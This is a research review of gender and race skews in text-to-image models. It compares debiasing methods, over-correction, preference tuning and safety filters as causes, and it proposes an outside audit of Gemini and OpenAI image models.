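One way to correct a model is to continue its training until its pictures match chosen proportions. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. The user sets a target, such as half women and half men. The model generates pictures, and a loss (a number that training tries to reduce) measures how far their proportions are from the target. Training traces this loss back through the steps that produced the pictures and adjusts the model accordingly. Shen and colleagues reduced gender bias significantly even when they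 trained only five "soft tokens", which are learned inputs that act like extra words in the prompt. They also tested an unequal target, aiming for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use rewards instead. Their method, Fair-GRPO, has the model draw 20 pictures for a prompt, and a classifier labels the gender, age and race of each figure. Each picture then gets a reward that depends on how many others in the batch have the same label. For gender, it is essentially

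reward = log(pictures of the other gender / pictures of the same gender).

If 15 pictures show women and 5 show men, each picture of a man gets a reward of log(15/5), or about 1.1, and each picture of a woman gets −1.1. Training makes the pictures with higher rewards more likely. With ten of each, all the rewards are zero and no longer shift the balance. If the model starts producing more men than women for a training prompt, the rewards change sign and move it back towards an even split. A separate penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original so that its pictures don't deteriorate.

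Chen and colleagues report entropy, the measure that OpenAI used for 4o image generation. With only two genders, readers can calculate the larger group's share from the entropy, but they can't tell whether that group is men or women. On neutral portrait prompts, tuning reduced the larger share from about 75% to 63% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from about 57% to 51% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

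They also tested prompts that describe the person with an adjective, which gave less even results. The table shows the share of the larger gender for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, calculated from their entropies.

| Word in the prompt | Larger gender before | Larger gender after |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 99.5% | 90.7% |
| Intelligent | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Successful | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| Compassionate | 87.5% | 78.5% |
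| Poor | 84.7% | 73.0% |
| Unprofessional | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Professional | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Gentle | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| Trustworthy | 56.7% | 63.5% |

Six words became more balanced and three became less balanced. For "trustworthy", the majority may have grown from 57% to 64% or switched from one gender to the other, which would be an over-correction. The published scores don't show which happened. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with sample pictures for "professional" that have a near-even gender split, but in their full results the word became less balanced.

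The training prompts may explain the uneven results. Chen and colleagues trained mainly on neutral prompts, for which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already produced nearly equal numbers of men and women, so the tuning had little gender imbalance to correct. The tuning also pushed the model towards more varied ages and races, and those changes could have altered the gender balance for words such as "professional".

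The same benchmark helps show how unusual Gemini is. Chen and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on 300 neutral portrait prompts that varied details such as lighting and facial expression. The most lopsided model, Blip3-o, drew one gender about 82% of the time. FLUX.1-dev, which drew mostly women in the hospital portraits, was at about 75%, and four models were below 60%. None favoured either gender nearly as strongly as Gemini, which drew 99% women for "a person". Their opening example does show a female lean, with women making up the vast majority of the pictures for "a clear photo of a person".

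### Editing how the model reads the prompt

Other methods leave the image model's weights unchanged and alter the encoded prompt. Before the model generates an image, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) edits these numbers in four steps.

First, Fu and colleagues encode a small set of prompts that name a gender or race, such as "a lady playing computer". Second, they average the embeddings for each group and find the directions in which the averages differ. Third, they compute a projection that removes most of the variation in those directions and keeps as much of the rest as possible. After this step, the embedding for "firefighter" contains less information about gender. The people in the pictures can then look unnaturally neutral, so fourth, they add back a random amount of a group's typical features, which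 they call empirical noise. Stable Diffusion 3 then draws the picture from the edited embeddings.

They tested the method on 100 professions with 12 pictures each. Their fairness score is 1 minus the gap between the shares of men and women, so it also doesn't show which gender is in the majority. The score rose from 0.167 to 0.56, meaning the larger gender's average share fell from about 92% to 72%. With only 12 pictures per profession, a perfectly balanced model would still average about 61% by chance.

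A separate experiment with firefighters does show the direction of the skew. Fu and colleagues varied the strength of the noise from −5 to 15 and counted men and women at each setting. Negative values gave mostly men, values around zero gave a more even split, and large positive values gave mostly women. This shows that a correction can go past its target, since the model and the prompt stayed the same and only the noise strength changed. They did it deliberately, to see what the setting does, so it isn't evidence that developers make this mistake.

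The balance point was also slightly off-centre. The share of women began to rise clearly only at positive values, which Fu and colleagues attribute to a male majority in the prompts they used to build the projection. A developer therefore has to find the right strength by testing, and the best setting for firefighters may be wrong for another job. Fu and colleagues don't publish the same curve for other professions.

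In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for gender in a different representation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a small number of active features, on biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. They then calculated how the features for men and women differ within each profession, and subtracted a little of that difference when the image model drew someone in that profession. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the majority gender's share, averaged across 83 professions, fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 83.5%.

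An older method in their comparison, which they call Prompt Debias, failed much more dramatically. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix meant to remove gender. With this method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a man in 99.6% of pictures when the prompt explicitly asked for a woman. For neutral prompts, the share of the more common gender rose to 99.8%. The score doesn't show which gender that was, but a model that draws men when asked for women would almost certainly draw men for "a person" too.

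If so, Prompt Debias over-corrected for every job that the original model drew mostly as women. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew every nurse as a woman, and the method would have turned nearly all of them into men. Critics suspect Gemini of skewing in the opposite direction, but the example shows that a debiasing method can cause an extreme skew. The result may not be typical, since the same method did far less damage in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it drew the wrong gender for about 15% of the prompts that asked for a woman.

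### Results job by job

Averages over many professions can hide overshoots in a few, so results for single jobs are more useful. *How Bias Binds*, by Li, Chang and Chen, reports some for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 pictures per job. Its discrepancy measure is 0 for an even split and grows as the pictures become more one-sided. The paper compares its own method, CBC, with three existing ones. SelfDisc adds a learned gender direction inside the model, DGDebias steers the sampling steps towards a target distribution, and FairQueue learns additions to the prompt.

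| Job | No correction | SelfDisc | DGDebias | FairQueue | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SelfDisc nearly balanced the genders in images of chief executives and mechanics, but it didn't change the balance for nurses and made assistants slightly more one-sided. A correction that adds women everywhere would produce that pattern if the assistants already leaned female, but secretaries became more balanced, which doesn't fit. The discrepancy measure doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, so we can't confirm whether SelfDisc added women everywhere.

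FairQueue balanced the genders almost perfectly, but its score for how well the pictures match the prompt fell from 0.67 to 0.12 for nurses and from 0.60 to 0.19 for mechanics. Many of the pictures probably no longer looked like a nurse or a mechanic, so the equal shares mean little.

Clothing and accessories made the corrections less reliable. Li and colleagues added phrases such as "wearing a pink hat" to the prompts, because objects have gender associations too. With these additions, DGDebias made four of the five jobs more one-sided than without correction. For nurses the discrepancy rose from 0.63 to 0.90, and for mechanics from 0.69 to 0.93. These jobs either moved further in their original direction or crossed to the other gender. Prompt rewriters often add clothes and objects, so a correction tested on short prompts may behave differently in a product.

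### The same push on different prompts

A simple calculation shows why one correction can be right for some prompts and overshoot on others. Suppose that a developer wants more women among chief executives and counts every training picture of a woman nine times. The odds, meaning the number of women divided by the number of men, then become nine times larger for every kind of picture. If the model follows the data,

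odds after = 9 × odds before.

This is a constant shift in log-odds, because multiplying the odds by nine always adds the same amount to their logarithm. How much the share of women changes depends on the starting share.

| Women before | Women after |
|---|---|
| 2.9% | 21% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The correction brings a job that started at 10% women to exactly 50%. But it takes a job that started at 30% to 79%, and a prompt that was already balanced to 90%. A developer who calibrated the correction on strongly male jobs and never tested "a person" would not notice the overshoot. Hidden gender words chosen with even odds don't have this problem, because they pull every prompt towards 50%.

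By the same calculation, Gemini would have needed a push that multiplied the odds of showing a woman by about 121 to go from 45% women, roughly the share in web pictures, to 99%. The same factor would take a job from 10% women to 93%.

Real corrections don't have to follow this formula, but one experiment comes close to it. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ten jobs, five stereotypically male and five female, with 100 pictures per job. The table gives the larger gender's average share of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev. The instruction in the second row is a request for fairness added to the prompt, such as "Please avoid gender bias."

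| Correction | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Fairness instruction | 75.4% | 99.0% |
| Prompt Debias | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| FairImagen | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| BioPro | 60.8% | 74.8% |

The fairness instruction made the male-typed jobs more balanced and the female-typed jobs less balanced, as a uniform push towards women would. If the larger gender always matched the stereotype, the share of women in the male-typed jobs rose from 10.4% to 24.6%, which multiplies their odds by about 2.8. The same factor would raise the share of women in the female-typed jobs from 96.8% to 98.8%, and the actual figure was 99.0%.

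In FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the model, the instruction had a stronger effect. The larger gender's share fell from 98.4% to 78.2% in male-typed jobs and rose from 98.6% to 100% in female-typed jobs. On the same assumption, the odds of an image showing a woman in the male-typed jobs rose about 17-fold. The same increase would take a balanced prompt from 50% to about 94% women, close to Gemini's overall 93.7%.

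That last step is an extrapolation, because Lin and colleagues did not test a balanced prompt. The agreement for the female-typed jobs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since shares so close to 100% leave little room for any other result. But a vague request for fairness that doesn't mention women could plausibly push the model towards women on every prompt. Prompt Debias shows the opposite pattern in the table, as if it pushed towards men, which is consistent with its behaviour in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

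BioPro balanced both groups of jobs better because its correction depends on the direction of the original skew. Like FairImagen, it removes gender directions from the embedding. That step alone hardly helped, leaving the two groups at 87.8% and 96.4%, because the model still has to give the person in the picture some appearance. Lin and colleagues therefore add a calibration that moves the embedding towards men for prompts that give mostly women, and towards women for prompts that give mostly men. The developer has to measure p0 before choosing the correction, so the calibration never pushes a female-typed job towards women.

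### Corrections at several stages

Several modest corrections can also add up to an overshoot. Developers change data, filters, captions, tuning and prompts separately, often with different teams. For example, one team might find 10% women among chief executives and reweight the training pictures to multiply the odds of a woman by nine. Another team, working from the original measurement, might choose tuning examples that also multiply the odds by nine. Either change alone would give 50% women, but together they multiply the odds by 81 and give 90%.

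Guidance can magnify a correction further. If a change affects only the pictures matching a prompt, the formula used for GLIDE raises it to the power of the guidance scale. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of female chief executives and leaves all other pictures alone. A guidance scale of 3 would turn the doubling into a factor of eight. The share of women would rise from 10% to about 47%, although women make up only about 18% of chief executives in the reweighted training data.

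Combined corrections don't always overshoot. A final prompt rewriter that adds "man" and "woman" equally often reduces an excess of women from earlier stages. OpenAI changed both the safety filters and the prompt rewriter for DALL·E 3, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the two changes together corrected more than OpenAI intended.

### Preference tuning as a rival explanation

Preference tuning is the main alternative to over-correction as an explanation for why image models default to young, female faces. Mannering and colleagues found that optimising for the reward model HPSv2.1 made faces younger and more feminine, and they link the change to a preference for attractive faces.

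The link between a face's attractiveness and its score varies between reward models. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, all trained on human choices between pictures, gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The link was weakest in ImageReward, and it disappeared when a caption written by a language model replaced the generic "a photo of a face". Mannering and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions to ImageReward's raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste. ImageReward also turned many women into men in the experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which may be related to this weaker link.

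Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores for pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. The models generally scored male faces higher in mostly male occupations and female faces higher in mostly female ones. They still scored male faces higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but the reverse did not happen in mostly male ones. Tuning on these scores would therefore probably exaggerate job stereotypes and add a male lean. Such tuning could contribute to the skew of OpenAI's models, in which case raw web data would explain less of that skew than Balestri supposed.

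Their results on race fit Gemini better. After they optimised pictures for ImageReward, 76.1% of the figures that had not looked white before now did. The share was 89.2% for HPS, another reward model trained on human preferences. This kind of optimisation could explain why Balestri's audit labelled nearly all of Gemini's figures white. A reward model that gave higher scores to both white faces and attractive women could explain both Gemini's race skew and its gender skew.

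Preference tuning can also interact with a safety filter. Optimising for PickScore increased the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If a product blocks such pictures after generation, it will discard more pictures of women than of men, and its users will see a higher share of men than the model produced.

Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise without retraining the models. The most direct before-and-after figures on changing a model's weights come from video. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared two video generators with versions that developers had tuned on human preferences. The prompts described a person of a stated ethnicity doing something such as baking or fishing, without giving a gender. The share of women fell from 25.9% to 23.5% in the first pair and from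 12.1% to 8.5% in the second.

Both generators leaned strongly male before tuning, and the shifts are small. The second generator's developers also used three reward models at once, including HPSv2.1, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, these results are the opposite of what the rival explanation predicts. The subject of the prompt may explain why. A picture of a face can be judged on beauty, but a video of someone fishing also has to look like fishing, which a reward model may associate with men.

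Cai and colleagues traced part of the difference between reward models to their human raters. They looked at pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Raters preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. The first result is borderline, and the second could easily be chance. But Cai and colleagues also tuned one video model with different reward models, and those favouring men or women shifted the gender of the people in the videos. Preference tuning can therefore change gender even when nobody intends to correct a bias.

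None of these experiments isolates preference tuning as the cause of a female majority for a prompt as general as "a person". Mannering and colleagues come closest, because they used faces and tuned a model's weights. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published the share of women in its models' images before and after preference tuning.

### Language models that choose a gender

Language models write many of the prompts that image models receive, so a gender skew in those prompts can carry over to the images. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) report seven experiments on OpenAI's language models. In the first, they gave GPT twenty phrases with feminine stereotypes and twenty with masculine ones, and asked it to describe a likely writer of each. It attributed masculine phrases to women more often than feminine phrases to men. For example, it consistently described a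 woman as the writer of a misspelt sentence about loving football and practising with a cousin called Michael.

In moral dilemmas from the other experiments, GPT-4 considered it more acceptable to abuse a man than a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It also agreed with a woman using violence against a man for that purpose, but disagreed with a man using violence against a woman. The difference did not appear for torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality. It also disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations, so a developer who tested the model only with direct questions could miss it.

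The asymmetry in the first experiment resembles over-correction. If a model that readily places women in masculine roles, but seldom men in feminine ones, rewrote image prompts, it would add women to male-typed jobs and leave nurses female. Fulgu and Capraro think the asymmetry reflects society, where efforts to bring women into traditionally male roles have gained more momentum than efforts to bring men into traditionally female ones.

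The study tested only finished models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's fine-tuning caused the asymmetry. That would require asking the same questions of a version that had only learned to predict text. Campaigns for women in football also appear in news articles and on web pages, so a model could learn the association from its training data before any fine-tuning. Separating the effects of a correction from those of web data is as hard for language models as for image models.

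## Tests that separate over-correction from the effects of web data

In the tuning experiments, researchers knew what had changed a model's gender skew because they had tuned the model themselves. Nobody outside Google or OpenAI has that knowledge of Gemini or GPT Image 1.5. But the possible causes should affect the pictures, the rewritten prompts and the training data differently, and outsiders can check some of these effects.

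Four explanations are worth comparing. The developer may have over-corrected. The model may reproduce the gender skew in its web data. A safety filter may have removed more pictures of one gender. Or the developer may have favoured attractive pictures, in data selection or preference tuning, and accidentally shifted the gender balance.

| Explanation | Skew for a neutral prompt | Pattern across jobs | Race and age |
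|---|---|---|---|
| Over-correction | Opposite to the skew before the change | A shift towards one gender in every job, or smaller differences between jobs | More varied, if the developer also tuned for race |
| Web data | Same as in pictures with similar captions | Close to the order in the captions | Close to the mix in the data |
| Safety filter | Usually more male | Order roughly unchanged | No clear prediction |
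| Preference tuning or selection for looks | Either way, depending on the scoring model | Stronger job stereotypes | Often whiter and younger |

Any of the four causes could produce a female skew for "a person". A safety filter could do so, for example, if it were stricter with pictures of men. The direction of a skew is therefore weak evidence for any one cause, and several may act together.

### The same model with and without the change

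The most direct test is to run the same model with and without the suspected intervention and see whether the share of women crosses the target.

Developers can run this test at every stage because they keep the versions of a model from before and after tuning. Outsiders can run it only on open-weight models, and only for steps they can remove, such as the system prompt. Many newer image models use a language model to encode the user's words together with this standing instruction. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) encoded neutral job prompts with and without it. Removing the instruction weakened the gender associations in the encoded prompts, and made gendered words much rarer when the language model turned the encodings back into words.

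A system prompt, such as Qwen-Image's, may have nothing to do with gender, so a difference between the two runs shows that a step affects gender, but not that the developer meant to correct anything. The decoded words also predict the pictures only roughly. In Park and colleagues' test, the two agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time.

The size of a shift doesn't show its purpose either. Cai and colleagues tuned copies of one video model with five different reward models. Three were ordinary, and the team built the other two, one to favour men and the other to favour women, using 2.94 million pairs of pictures in which the picture of the favoured gender was always labelled as the better one. The table converts their published scores into shares.

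| Version of the video model | Women | White figures |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 4% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 39% | 93% |
| PickScore | 31% | 88% |
| Built to prefer men | 2% | Not reported |
| Built to prefer women | 35% | Not reported |

HPSv2.1 was not designed to change the gender balance of images, but it raised the share of women slightly more than the reward model built for that purpose. A large shift towards women can therefore be unintended. Even the reward model built to change the balance did not raise women above half, because the image model started with so few.

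The figures for white people are estimates. They assume that Cai and colleagues measured each group's share against an equal split among the groups that appeared, which is the only interpretation consistent with the published scores.

Later steps can also hide the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a prompt rewriter specifies a gender in every request and chooses women half the time. If the image model follows the rewritten prompts, half of its output will show women, whatever it would have drawn by default. Switching off an earlier correction would then have no visible effect, so a developer has to test each step with the others both on and off.

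*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a method called cross-tuning, which separates the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. The study covers 32 cognitive biases in language models, but the design would also work for gender in image models. Researchers take two pretrained models and tune each one on the data meant for the other. If the skew follows the tuning data, tuning is the main cause, and if each model keeps its own skew, pretraining is. Google and OpenAI are unlikely to exchange tuning data, but either could tune an open-weight model on its own data and report whether the share of women changed.

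Other methods examine the inside of a finished model. *FairFlow* (2026) gave FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 pairs of prompts that named the same job but a different gender or race. It copied a single layer's internal values from the first prompt's run into the second's, then measured how closely the resulting picture resembled the first prompt's picture. The effect was concentrated in certain layers. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) proposes separate measures for the bias that the diffusion stage introduces and for amplification between the text and the picture, and concludes that diffusion itself adds to gender bias.

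These methods locate gender within the model, but they can't show whether it came from web captions or later tuning, because training at any stage can change the same layers.

### Counting the rewritten prompts

If a product returns the rewritten prompt with each picture, anyone can count how often the rewriter names a gender (a) and how often that gender is female (q). The share of women in pictures whose prompts name no gender is an estimate of the image model's own default (p0). If the target is equal shares, the rewriter has over-corrected when p0 is below 50%, q is above 50%, and a is large enough that women make up more than half of all the pictures.

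This test needs little data. The revised prompts that Hammad and Sowah received from DALL·E 3's API would have been enough to estimate a to within three percentage points.

Counting gender words in a log of rewritten prompts can miss part of the effect, because added details such as a blazer can shift the gender of the people depicted without naming it. Gender can also be introduced while the model encodes the prompt, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, which leaves no rewritten text to count. A log without gender words is therefore evidence only against correction that adds such words to the prompt.

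### Comparing the pictures with the training data

The web-data explanation predicts that the share of women in the images generated for a prompt should be close to the share in training pictures with similar captions. For GPT Image 1.5, training pictures captioned "human being" would show mostly men, and those captioned "someone" would show mostly women. A large mismatch would count against the explanation, but a match would not rule out tuning that had the same effect.

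OpenAI would have to make the comparison with its own data. Outsiders can use LAION as a stand-in. For early Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, they can count the training data directly, and there the correlation across words was 0.80. They need to choose captions that resemble the prompt, because Seshadri and colleagues found that careless matching made a model look much more biased than its data.

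Counts from web data can also remove the need to assume an intervention. Cordero and colleagues suggested that guardrails might explain why DALL·E 3 drew 94% of criminals as men. But Girrbach and colleagues found that men appear in LAION-400M pictures with crime-related captions 57% more often than their overall share would predict. Web data could therefore account for much of this skew without any guardrail.

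A developer could test whether selecting pictures for looks changes the share of women by counting men and women before and after each round of selection. The LAION-Aesthetics data come in several versions, from about 1.2 billion pictures with a score of at least 4.5 to about 625,000 with at least 6.5. In the smaller set, Taylor and colleagues found "woman" or "women" in 15,706 captions, more than any other identity term they checked. They compared caption words with chance and did not count the people in the pictures, so the effect on the share of women remains to be measured, which anyone with enough storage and a gender classifier could do.

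Testing the effect of a safety filter requires a similar count and ideally two models, one trained on the filtered data and one on all the data. If the filter caused a male skew, the model trained on all the data should draw more women, as it did for "a ceo" in OpenAI's GLIDE experiment. The keyword counts alone would not have shown the size of that effect. Training two large models is expensive, but a university group could train small ones on part of LAION to compare filters.

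### Race, age and successive versions

Anyone can test for over-correction by labelling race and age, as well as gender, in the same pictures. A female skew alongside more racial variety would support over-correction, but 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures were white, which counts against broad diversity tuning.

Race is also evidence against the web-data explanation for GPT Image 1.5, because the model does not simply reproduce the people found on the web. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled about four times as many figures white as Black. Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5 found 1,550 white figures and 38 Black ones, a ratio of about 41 to 1. If OpenAI's data resemble LAION, the model drew Black people about a tenth as often as expected from the overall mix. Captions may explain part of the gap, and the two studies used different classifiers.

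Preference tuning could make the people in either GPT Image 1.5's or Gemini's pictures whiter. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the reward models HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest, even for negative words such as "dishonest". Both models also ranked white men above white women, so tuning on their scores should produce pictures closer to GPT Image 1.5's than to Gemini's. But in Cai and colleagues' video experiment, HPSv2.1 raised the shares of both women and white people, a combination also seen in Gemini's pictures. Very white output is therefore a reason to suspect preference tuning, but it doesn't show which gender the tuning favoured.

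Age is a weaker clue, because web pictures already show women as younger than men. An auditor should compare ages between the two models separately for women and men.

Tracking a product over time is useful when a change has a known date. Someone who had sampled DALL·E 2 every day in July 2022 could have measured the change on the 18th, when OpenAI introduced its hidden words. Most changes are unannounced, but a sudden jump is still worth investigating because skews can be quite stable. Between Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average share of women in Vandewiele and colleagues' hospital portraits changed by at most five points for any job. Regularly rerunning one unchanged open-weight model would also help an auditor check that an apparent jump doesn't come from a new classifier.

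### The pattern across professions

An outsider who can't switch off an intervention may still recognise it from how it affects images of different jobs. Three kinds of change each produce a distinct pattern across jobs.

A constant push multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by the same factor in every job, like the ninefold weighting in the earlier example. The ranking of jobs by share of women stays the same, and a push towards women never lowers that share in any job. Tuning that adds women everywhere would have roughly this effect. A safety filter that removes women evenly would instead lower the odds by roughly the same factor in every job.

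Under the formula used for DALL·E 3, the rewriter names men and women in the same fixed ratio for every job. If it names a gender in a fraction a of prompts, the differences between jobs shrink to (1 − a) of their former size. For example, if it names a gender in 80% of prompts, a 90-point gap between two jobs becomes 18 points. This rewriting adds men to images of nurses as well as women to images of surgeons.

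Preference tuning may widen the differences instead, because reward scores tend to follow job stereotypes. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that, on average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences in score were about occupations, so tuning on these scores should affect job prompts especially strongly.

The next table applies each change to four imaginary jobs. The constant push multiplies the odds by 6. The rewriter names a gender in 80% of prompts and chooses women for 70% of those. The widening squares the odds.

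| Women before | Constant push | Fixed-ratio rewriting | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 57% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 72% | 62% | 16% |
| 60% | 90% | 68% | 69% |
| 95% | 99% | 75% | 99.7% |

Jobs usually held by women are the most informative. If a model draws mostly female surgeons and only female nurses, there may be a constant push towards women. If it draws male nurses as well as female surgeons, prompt rewriting is more likely.

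DALL·E 3's API results look like the effect of prompt rewriting. In Hammad and Sowah's data, women made up 2% of Stable Diffusion XL's surgeons and 100% of its nurses. In DALL·E 3, they made up 82% of surgeons and, judging from the published average for the four models, about 84% of nurses. The estimate for nurses is rough, because the same calculation is off by ten percentage points for chief executives. Still, DALL·E 3 had almost no gap between the two jobs, and a smaller share of its nurses were women. A constant push towards women can't produce that pattern unless DALL·E 3's default share of women among nurses was far lower than Stable Diffusion XL's.

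However, the ratio was not completely fixed. DALL·E 3's drivers and architects were split almost evenly by gender, far below the roughly 80% that would fit the surgeons and nurses. The rewriter probably chose gender partly by job.

FLUX.1-dev gives a different result. This table shows the average share of women across all five versions of Vandewiele and colleagues' portrait prompts, and how much higher the odds of getting a woman are with FLUX.1-dev than with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

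| Job | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev | Odds, FLUX.1-dev against SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 3% | 8% | 77% | 108 times |
| Cardiologist | 7% | 8% | 27% | 5 times |
| Hospital director | 18% | 15% | 83% | 22 times |
| Paramedic | 37% | 33% | 91% | 17 times |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | Cannot be calculated |

The jobs fall in nearly the same order in FLUX.1-dev as in SDXL, with only surgeons and cardiologists changing places. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of the four jobs other than nurses would agree at least this closely one time in six. The changes in odds also vary far too much between jobs for a correction that shifts every job's odds equally. Different captions for surgeons and cardiologists could produce this pattern without any correction. The two models also come from different developers, so SDXL is only a substitute for an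 earlier version of FLUX.1-dev.

Contreras's audit allows a similar check on Google's Imagen 4. For jobs without a strong stereotype, the odds that a picture showed a woman were about nine times higher in Imagen 4 than in GPT Image 1. If Google had started with a model like OpenAI's and raised those odds by the same factor for every job, Imagen 4 should have drawn about seven women in 25 pictures for male-typed jobs, but it drew one.

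Nobody has published enough job prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but Balestri's four phrases can be used instead. This test assumes that Gemini would have drawn the same people as GPT Image 1.5 if Google had not changed anything. Men were 3.6 times as common in GPT's pictures for "a human being" as for "someone". A prompt rewriter that added "woman" to a fixed share of requests would have kept that ratio. Since Gemini drew 54 men for "a human being", it should then have drawn about 15 for "someone", but Balestri found only 2.

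A correction that multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor for every phrase fits somewhat better, though not well. Those odds were between 75 and 850 times higher in Gemini than in GPT, depending on the phrase, although the extremes are based on only two or three pictures. If Google did correct Gemini for gender, it is more likely to have tuned the model than to have used a simple prompt rewriter. But the calculation is only valid if GPT resembles an uncorrected Gemini.

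A more basic limit of the pattern test is that it can't distinguish web data with more women in every job from a correction that pushed every job towards women. Guidance can also widen the differences between jobs, as preference tuning does. The test is much better at excluding methods such as fixed-ratio rewriting than at showing that a correction took place.

### How far the tests have got

The table compares each case with the explanation people have proposed for it, or with over-correction where nobody has proposed one. "Fits" and "contradicted" mark known results, and a dash means the test doesn't apply.

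| Case and explanation | With and without | Prompt log | Data counts | Filter removed | Race and age | Versions | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Stable Diffusion: web data | – | – | Fits | Unknown | Unknown | Fits | Fits |
| GLIDE: safety filter | Fits | – | Mixed | Fits | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| DALL·E 3 through the API: over-correction | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Fits | Contradicted | Fits |
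| Gemini app in 2024: over-correction of gender | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fits | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: over-correction | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT Image 1.5: web data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted | Mixed | Unknown |
| FLUX.1-dev: over-correction | Unknown | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed |

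GLIDE is the only case with a direct comparison, which OpenAI published. Reweighting the data restored most of the missing women, so GLIDE is also marked "fits" in the first column.

The contradictions vary in seriousness. For DALL·E 3, the "versions" entry refers to OpenAI's account of a female default before the diversity tuning, an account based on pictures from the trial. Gemini's lack of racial variety rules out only a correction that covered race. For GPT Image 1.5, the ratio of white to Black figures rules out a simple copy of LAION's overall mix, but it could still reflect other web data.

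### An audit that outsiders could run

A small team could fill in several of the unknown entries by testing Google's and OpenAI's current image models side by side. It would need about 6,300 pictures from each.

| Part | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Pictures per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral phrases | Balestri's four, with and without "photorealistic" | 400 | 3,200 |
| Jobs | 24, from strongly male to strongly female | 100 | 2,400 |
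| Stated gender | "A woman", "a man", and two jobs with each gender stated | 50 | 300 |
| Consumer app | "A person", "someone", "a surgeon" and "a nurse" | 100 | 400 |

The sample sizes follow from the usual formula for a 95% margin of error,

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of women and n the number of pictures. At p = 50%, the margin is 4.9 points for 400 pictures and 9.8 points for 100. The average over the 24 jobs has a margin of about two points. If a model draws no women in 400 pictures, its true share is probably below 0.75%.

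The phrases without "photorealistic" would show whether that word influenced Balestri's results. The jobs should include several held mostly by women, such as nurse, secretary and receptionist, because these best distinguish a constant push towards one gender from prompt rewriting. The prompts with a stated gender measure how reliably each model produces the requested gender and how often the classifier is wrong.

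The team should use the API for most pictures and choose a fixed model version where the developer offers one. Each request should start a new conversation. Sending the prompts in random order over two weeks, alternating between the two products, would keep an unannounced update from affecting only one part of the audit.

The app pictures would show whether the access route matters, as it seemed to for DALL·E 3. With these sample sizes, the team could detect differences of about 11 to 14 points between the API and the app. It should use new accounts from at least two countries, because a product that uses the user's country could change the gender or race of the people it draws. When Hammad and Sowah asked Meta's Emu for a politician through WhatsApp, 86% of the pictures made with a Pakistani phone number contained a Pakistani flag, and those made with a Ghanaian number contained a Ghanaian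 one.

For every request, the team should save the time, the model version, the settings, the exact prompt, any rewritten prompt or other text returned, and the picture or refusal. Two people who don't know which model produced each picture should label at least 500 pictures from each model, with "unclear" as an option. A classifier could label the rest, and the team should publish its error rates for men and women separately. The team should report race and age in the same way, and release the pictures so that others can repeat the count.

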